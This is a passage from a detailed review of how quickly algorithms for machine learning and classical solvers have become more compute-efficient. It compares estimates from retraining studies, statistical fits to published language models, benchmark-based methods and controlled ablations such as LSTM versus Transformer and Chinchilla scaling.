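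One year of progress adds 0.159 to C, about the same as multiplying compute by 2.8 (0.154 × ln 2.8 ≈ 0.159). The compute needed for the same performance therefore halves about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to many resampled versions of their data, the halving time averaged nine months.

Their estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, the slow end would mean a tenfold saving and the fast end a more than ten-millionfold saving. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside the interval, so the two studies don't really disagree.

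Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their central estimate is faster. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. This can't explain much of the gap, because their own halving time for a 60% target is 7.7 months, and AlexNet gets about 63% on the same measure. The second is that retraining old networks with modern software gives them the benefit of later improvements. This matters only for classifiers whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer from hours of chip time, because faster software doesn't change the number of operations.

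They also divided the credit for higher accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. Because the three interact, each one's share depends on the order in which the factors change, so they averaged over every possible order. Epoch AI summarizes the result as about 45% from better algorithms, 45% from more compute and 10% from more data. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a network from 2016, but only 25% of that from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger network.

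Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute budgets grew fast enough to reduce the need for algorithms that save compute. That would fit the goal-directed account, but the evidence is thin. Their model assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, and they warn that their data can't show whether the rate changed. If algorithms account for a smaller share of overall progress, that may only be because compute grew faster.

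The model also can't test the compute-driven account. Its formula treats a year of progress as worth the same multiple of compute at every scale, so a method that helps only large networks would show up as general progress. When a reader asked whether compute and algorithms might work best in combination, Erdil or Besiroglu replied that the data had too few unusual cases to tell. People rarely train a modern design on a tiny budget or an old one on a huge budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* later listed scale-dependent gains among the factors that earlier estimates had mostly left out.

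At least one result suggests that such gains exist in vision. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy revisited a small network from 1989 that reads handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its errors by more than half with no extra compute. But when he replaced it with a miniature Vision Transformer, an image classifier built on the Transformer, the new model performed poorly with the same compute.

Readers in the same discussion disagreed sharply about causes. One argued that comparing models from different years can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. On this view, researchers have plenty of ideas but too little compute to find out which ones work. Another replied that these experiments are mostly small, and that researchers usually know how a method will perform before they try it in a big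 run, so halting the biggest runs would barely slow algorithmic progress. Both could be right, since the first was talking about all compute and the second only about the largest training runs, and Hernandez and Brown's data fit either view.

### Classical algorithms and solvers

Computer scientists have measured efficiency for much longer outside machine learning. A program that sorts a list either gets the order right or doesn't, so the main way to improve it is to reduce the computation it needs. The by-product and goal-directed accounts mostly coincide for such programs, because using less computation is the same as performing better.

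Even so, progress is very uneven. Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to see how the best algorithms for many problems had changed. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the algorithms for about half of the problems had improved little or not at all. The algorithms that did improve typically kept pace with Moore's law or beat it, at least for moderately large problems.

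So wanting to reduce computation isn't enough to achieve it. Some of the problems without progress probably can't be solved much faster. Quicksort, published in 1962, sorts n items in a number of steps proportional to n log n on average, and no method that works by comparing items can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Other problems may have attracted few researchers, and counting problems doesn't show which explanation applies.

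For some problems, researchers have separated the effects of better software and better hardware. A SAT solver looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions all at once. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers on new computers and new solvers on old ones, and found that 20 years of better algorithms had mattered at least as much as 20 years of better hardware.

This experiment also tests whether new algorithms depend on new hardware. Paul Christiano raised that question about chess programs in 2021, pointing out that some improvements help on any machine while others only adapt a program to bigger computers. Modern SAT solvers did well on old computers, which counts against the idea that their improvements depended on new hardware, at least for SAT.

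Koch and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for software that finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Between 2001 and 2020, computers became about 20 times faster. Algorithms became about nine times faster for linear programs, in which the quantities can take any value, and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, in which some must be whole numbers. The combined speedup from hardware and algorithms for mixed-integer programs is about a thousandfold.

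Robert Bixby had earlier measured a far larger speedup. He compared successive releases of commercial solvers on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, with hardware held fixed, and found that they became about 500,000 times faster over two decades ending around 2012. Hernandez and Brown calculate that speed doubled every 13 months. At that rate, solvers would become 600 times faster in ten years, a much larger gain than Koch and colleagues found over almost 20.

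Progress may have slowed after the period that Bixby studied, but the two periods overlap by about a decade, so the choice of problems and solvers probably matters too. Bixby also ran Gurobi, which sells such solvers, so he had an incentive to show large gains. But he capped the running time at 30,000 seconds per problem, which understated how slow the older solvers were and made the gain look smaller.

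Other fields fall in a narrower range. Katja Grace looked at six areas in 2013, including chess, factoring and physics simulation, and found that algorithms had usually contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress. Tom Adamczewski (2022) found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software in chess.

### Contests and shared test sets

Many of these fields have regular contests or standard test problems. SAT solvers and chess programs compete against each other, and the makers of commercial solvers compare their products on shared sets of problems. Grace found that progress in her six areas was mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves. The contests may have made progress steady, but the curves alone don't establish that.

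None of these studies compared fields that had contests with similar fields that had none. Grace thought her estimates were probably optimistic, because problems with good measures are likely to progress faster and problems that are going well get more attention. Some of the smoothness also comes from the measurement. Bixby's curve adds up the time spent on 1,892 problems, so a sudden breakthrough on a few of them would barely show.

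Shared tests plausibly speed up progress because, as either Erdil or Besiroglu pointed out, researchers could try an idea directly on ImageNet, see the score and adjust at once. But researchers also adapt their methods to the test. Training a classifier to resist deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet score, though it can make the classifier better at other image tasks after further training. Some of the measured progress on ImageNet may therefore be of little use for other tasks.

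Entrants in ImageNet's yearly contest, which ran until 2017, competed on accuracy, not training compute. Accuracy rose each year, but the record for lowest training compute didn't improve between GoogLeNet in 2014 and MobileNet in 2017, so the 16-month halving time averages over a gap of more than two years. The gap ended when designers started building networks for phones, which gave them a reason to save computation. A public leaderboard for efficiency, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), didn't catch on. It was last updated on June 1, 2020, less than two months after it was set up.

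## Statistical estimates from language models

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image classification by retraining old networks. The largest language models cost too much to retrain, and companies keep many of the details secret, so Ho and colleagues adapted the statistical model that Erdil and Besiroglu had fitted to published image classifiers.

### A scaling law that includes the date

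Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. They needed each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss on a standard text, and could find all four for 231 models. The standard texts were two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main analysis used at most three models from each paper, which left about 180.

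A simplified version of their equation is

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A larger α or β means loss falls faster with scale. The new variables are t, the number of years since a reference date, and a and b, the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. If a is 0.5, for example, a billion parameters reduce loss as much as 1.65 billion did a year earlier. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

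The equation leaves out E, the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Ho and colleagues found that including E made little difference to the halving time.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" tested about 90 versions of its equation on how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The preferred version estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Later estimates are less certain. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, and Epoch AI, using updated data, estimates that efficiency improves about threefold per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

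Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while compute budgets grew about a millionfold. Gundlach and colleagues, who later tried to attribute the 22,000-fold gain to individual innovations, give the period as 2012 to 2023, but the earliest model in the data with known training compute is from 2014.

Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. This isn't surprising, since nobody in 2014 was likely to spend a huge budget on a language model. They also warn against assuming that modern methods would make a tiny model 22,000 times more efficient, because some older designs beat the Transformer at small scale.

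Ho and colleagues also estimated that algorithms contributed only 5% to 40% of the improvement in performance, with larger models and datasets responsible for the rest. The share from algorithms seems to have fallen over time. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only about 7% of that from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the share fell mainly because compute budgets grew so quickly, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

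### The estimate depends on how much compute is worth

Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to the Transformer lowered loss by 4.6%, and that an older design would need about 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 46) to achieve the same reduction. The compute multiplier is large because loss falls slowly as compute increases.

This makes the yearly rate very sensitive to how much compute is estimated to lower loss. Suppose that loss falls 5% a year while compute quadruples every year. If quadrupling compute lowers loss by 3%, better methods contributed the other 2%, which is equivalent to two-thirds of a quadrupling, or 2.5 times as much compute. But if quadrupling compute lowers loss by only 1%, better methods contributed 4%, which is equivalent to four quadruplings, or 256 times as much compute.

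Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the fit by Ho and colleagues may misestimate the effect of compute. Some labs have better methods than others and take this into account when deciding how big a model to train, but the equation treats all labs in a given year as having equally good methods.

The resulting bias could make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the labs with the best methods also train the biggest models, some of the benefit of their methods will be attributed to size, and the estimate will be too low. But labs with excellent methods might not need huge models to beat their competitors, and labs with worse methods might use more compute to compensate. In that case, size will look less useful than it is, and the estimate will be too high.

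To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes, with the true rate of progress set to 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to be used with less (a correlation of −0.5). These figures depend on how much the simulations assume methods differ between labs, so they show only that the bias could be large.

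Whitfill also found some evidence that the published estimate is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly effect of better methods divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes that rate about nine times smaller. If the same correction applied to compute as a whole, the halving time would be more than six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

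The ninefold correction is probably too large. The experiments used a formula with a floor on the loss, so their β describes only the part of the loss above the floor. Without a floor, β describes the whole loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 therefore comes from the floor rather than from selection bias. Leaving out the floor also reduces the apparent effect of better methods by the same proportion, so it hardly changes the estimated rate of progress. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two results could differ for many other reasons.

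Anson Ho, the original paper's lead author, wrote for Epoch AI that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that compute requirements fall several-fold each year, partly because several estimation methods give similar answers. He also cites gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, which does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training compute. He calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold gain each year. The agreement between estimation methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most rely on public data about many of the same models, and none measures how well older algorithms would have performed with modern compute budgets.

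### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Benchmarks, or standard tests, can measure those gains, but each is useful for only a few years, because weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near 100%.

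Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fitted

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is again the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and s describes how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. GPT-4 gets a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

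The next step was to separate better methods from more compute, using

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Each generation included four models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, so differences in method couldn't distort k in the way that Whitfill described. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

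This method avoids much of the selection problem, but it relies on just 12 models from one company. The estimates of k range from 0.20 for Llama 2 to 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which changes the estimated yearly gain from fourfold to 20-fold. Allowing for statistical error, the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 result less but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

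### Catching up with an existing model

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to their compute over time.

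The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold. The author also considered other evidence and estimated a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Many of the lines rest on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. One falls 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Continuing at that pace for a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

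One critic argued that the 60-fold figure was mainly due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a huge amount of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach some level, the next model to reach it will look like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, although algorithms had not become ten times better in that week.

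The author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, because newer developers train more specifically for benchmarks and newer models use more compute when answering. But both agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up. For one level of capability, one forecast that the compute requirement would fall 20-fold over the following year, and the other forecast 13-fold.

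Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. The first lab has to find out whether something is possible at all, and may use far more compute than necessary to get there sooner. Its competitors then know that it can be done, and sometimes how. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, using 3% of the training compute.

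Distillation complicates these estimates because the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then distills it into a smaller one with 3 × 10²³ FLOP that performs almost as well. Counting only the small model's compute gives a 33-fold gain, but the lab needed the large model to make the small one this way. Distillation also doesn't help anyone build a better model than the best teacher available. These limits matter little for predicting how soon a capability will become cheap, but they make the catch-up rate misleading for forecasting the best models that a fixed compute budget can produce.

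The fast catch-up rate somewhat supports the goal-directed account, since a company that matches an existing model often competes on cost. But the rate partly results from the leading lab's spending, so we can't use it to determine how much the follower could have saved alone. Prices for running models suggest slower algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms make a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year.

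### Reasoning models

Some gains arrive all at once, as when OpenAI introduced o1 in late 2024. It was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the size of this gain in pretraining compute, using a curve fitted to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it estimated that an ordinary model would need about nine times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably based on, to match o1.

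A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave gains of 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to training compute, but running the model took much more compute than before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain (on a log scale) to the new training and half to the longer answers.

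The tenfold figure depends on Claude 3.7 Sonnet being basically Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Newer GPT models benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the benefit of compute, which would understate the gain from reasoning. The gain also varies by task, and about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

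Reasoning models fit the by-product account fairly well. They reach a given score with much less training compute, but their answers are so much longer that a company mainly trying to reduce its total costs would be unlikely to choose this method.

### What a yearly trend can and can't show

The main estimates are:

| Source | Period | Measure | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | About 3× | 1.5–64× |
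| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to late 2025 | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | About 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to late 2025 | Combined benchmarks, models with the best methods | About 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Catch-up on a benchmark index | 16–60× | 2–200× (author's overall view) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2024–2025 | Benchmark gain from reasoning models | About 10×, once only | 1–100× |
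| Epoch AI, 2026 | Recent years | Best guess for all stages of training | About 10× | 2–50× |

Papers from the second half of 2026 still rely on these older figures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year. Tadepalli, writing in October, found that efficiency estimates from the existing literature differed by a factor of ten. Efficiency may also not improve at a constant yearly rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

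A precise yearly rate wouldn't show what caused the improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth not explained by growth in labor and capital. Similarly, the time trend is the improvement left after accounting for compute. It includes new architectures, cleaner data and better tuning, but also changes in how researchers test their models. The trend would be the same whether researchers were seeking higher scores or lower costs, so it can't distinguish the by-product account from the goal-directed one.

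The compute-driven account is hard to test because compute grew almost every year, so a fitted trend can reflect an old method's growing advantage instead of new inventions, as in Byrnes's example of the Transformer. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the exponents α and β changed over time, one way to let gains depend on scale, and these predicted the data almost as well as their preferred version. As with the image classifiers, there are too few small recent models and large old ones to settle the question.

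Ho and colleagues checked whether progress slowed after the Transformer appeared and found that, if anything, it sped up slightly. They took this as evidence that the Transformer was not the last big innovation, but a Transformer whose advantage grew with compute could produce the same pattern. Looking at progress in other designs might have helped, but the estimate became too noisy to use when they excluded Transformers.

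The distortion also depends on how often people measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months. Because compute would hardly change between comparisons, their internal figures would be much less distorted than those from a study covering many years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that, even if most gains depend on scale, researchers may have developed methods suited to large compute budgets because those budgets were growing. If budgets had stayed flat, researchers might have found different methods that worked well at small scale. Progress would then slow less than the compute-driven account predicts.

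Scale can't explain everything either. Epoch AI notes that models improved a lot in the year before its February 2026 analysis without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely reason. Better data might also help explain why the estimated gains are so large. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet their architectures aren't that different.

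To separate these causes, researchers need compute and algorithms to vary independently. Whitfill suggests finding an event that changed how much compute labs could use without changing their algorithms, or running experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms.

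## Controlled experiments on individual innovations

The surest way to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute is to train an old design and a new one on the same text with the same amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several of the main changes to language models up to 2023, to test whether the gains account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models. In small models, the gains fall far short. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the rest appears only in large models.

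### Replacing one component at a time

Their ablations started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped in an older version of one component, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That was the lowest loss every version could reach, and it is poor (a perplexity of about 200).

| Newer component | What it changes | Gain over the older version |
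|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a convenient range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function each unit applies to its input | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler formula for normalizing | 1.09× |
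| Newer learning-rate schedules | How fast the adjustments shrink during training | Under 1.05× |

The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues reverted everything in the table except the optimizer (AdamW) and called the result a Retro Transformer. The modern version was 1.33 times more efficient than this, while the product of the separate gains was 3.55. When they went back further, to the design that came before the Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9 and the product was 21.7.

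Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines have improved. If that's right, multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers gives too large a total. But the size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the gain over the Retro Transformer from 1.33 to 2.7.

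Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other papers for changes they couldn't easily test: 2× for mixture of experts (the approach used in the Switch Transformer), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9× they had measured, these give about 76×, which leaves a 290-fold gap to explain.

### Gains that grow with scale

The design before the Transformer was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer compares the tokens with each other directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute:

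Transformer: R = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: R = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

R is the loss minus 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss on this text. Because the exponents differ, halving R takes about 1,700 times more compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 18. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

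The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that the newer components help about equally at every scale. They found the same for the choice of optimizer.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352× gain. Correcting how developers divided compute between parameters and data contributes another 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, they divided the credit on a log scale, which attributes 88% to the two scale-dependent changes. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

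Sanderson and colleagues tested scale dependence more directly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by trying the same changes on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
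| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They classified the first three changes as independent of compute and the last two as dependent on it. But the combined gain from the first three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The last two only went from harmful to roughly neutral, so the experiment doesn't show that they help at any scale. A reader of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the team's summary of its work, also pointed out that multi-query attention is meant to make inference more efficient, but the experiment measured only training loss. With two model sizes and short training runs, these results are weak evidence either way.

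### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters and more tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into parameters, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in about equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling.

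Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the earlier advice, taking the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the two rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
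| Chinchilla | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The Kaplan model is much too big for the amount of text it is trained on. With the Chinchilla split, a developer could reach the same loss with 3.4× less compute. At the slightly larger 2023 compute budget, the reduction is 3.7×, the figure included in the total above. The formula implies almost no reduction at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 7× at 10²³, so this gain depends on scale even though it involves no new architecture or optimizer.

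Later work traced the mistake to using small models in the 2020 experiments, leaving out the parameters that represent individual tokens, and using the same warm-up period for every run. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected it for two years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. The 3.7× figure also depends on developers having followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

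### The choice of reference algorithm

If a gain depends on scale, its growth rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the lab's algorithmic efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, so a gain of 1,000× in the first year would reach about 4,300× three years later. Measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, the gain stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero.

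Both figures are correct. The first measures how badly an LSTM would do with today's budgets, which matters little to a lab that wouldn't train one. The second is more useful for forecasting because it measures progress relative to current methods.

Hernandez and Brown avoid the problem by measuring at a fixed level of performance, AlexNet's accuracy. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is much more vulnerable to it because it covers a wide range of compute budgets.

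### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the curve by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI described an earlier version of this extrapolation as heroic and noted that the team had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

Over that distance, small errors in the exponents have a large effect on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The total has also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gave 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The share attributed to the two scale-dependent changes has varied less. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic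 Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, put it at 91% at 2025 budgets.

The biggest worry is probably that the LSTM could have been better. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Single settings can matter a lot. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team also used only one-layer LSTMs because two layers did worse at every size they tried, but that might not hold for a model a thousand times larger. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues nearly closed the gap by choosing better settings.

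Other evidence on exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster than LSTMs in speech models, while several other studies found that architecture hardly changes the exponent. Sanderson and colleagues used published translation results to estimate the Transformer's advantage at 20× to 50×. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 77× at 2017 budgets is somewhat higher but comparable. The Transformer's advantage at moderate scale is therefore fairly well supported, much more so than the 352× estimate at 2023 scale.

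The experiments could also understate scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so a Transformer had little chance to benefit from comparing distant words. They also treated mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above 2×.

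### Better data

Byrnes takes these results to mean that learning algorithms have improved slowly since the Transformer. He guesses that the gain since 2018 is less than 10×, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He allows 3× for mixture of experts, 1.5× for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2× for those they left out.

He assigns the rest of the progress to four other categories: methods that reduce the compute needed for long texts, tuning code to the hardware, better data, and new kinds of training that are hard to express as efficiency. Gains from tuning are limited, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy, and they are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts the share of their capacity it uses from 60% to 40%. Engineers who get it back to 60% have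 achieved a 1.5× gain. But an outsider who measures compute by the number of chips has already counted the recovered capacity, so multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would count it twice.

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of the field's more than 40 innovations. One they omitted, an optimizer called Muon, improves efficiency by about 2× on its own. A member of the Gundlach team replied that they were explaining an estimate that ends in mid-2023, before Muon and several of the others appeared. The commenter also pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which might explain the result.

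Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested that kind of explanation directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

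This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems to. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best split between parameters and data for every recipe, so the comparison excludes both of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. The remaining changes are of the kind that also gave small gains in the ablations.

The combined gain from data and recipes was again smaller than the product of their separate gains. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× gives about 44×. They describe data and recipes as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

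The choice of benchmarks probably favors data. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 data on these tests, but it might do better on tests of programming or law. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm, and filtering too hard means repeating the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gains from filtering shrink as compute budgets grow, unlike the gains from the Transformer, which increase.

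Better data also can't explain much of the 22,000-fold estimate. As Byrnes points out, Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, and better training data reduces that loss only slightly. But better data could explain much of the faster progress that later studies found on benchmarks. To that extent, the compute-driven account is incomplete, because a developer can switch to better text without a bigger budget.

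Patel and Han also doubt that compute efficiency is the right way to value work on model design. Much of that work kept training from breaking down as models grew, which made larger compute budgets usable. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

### The compute needed to invent a method

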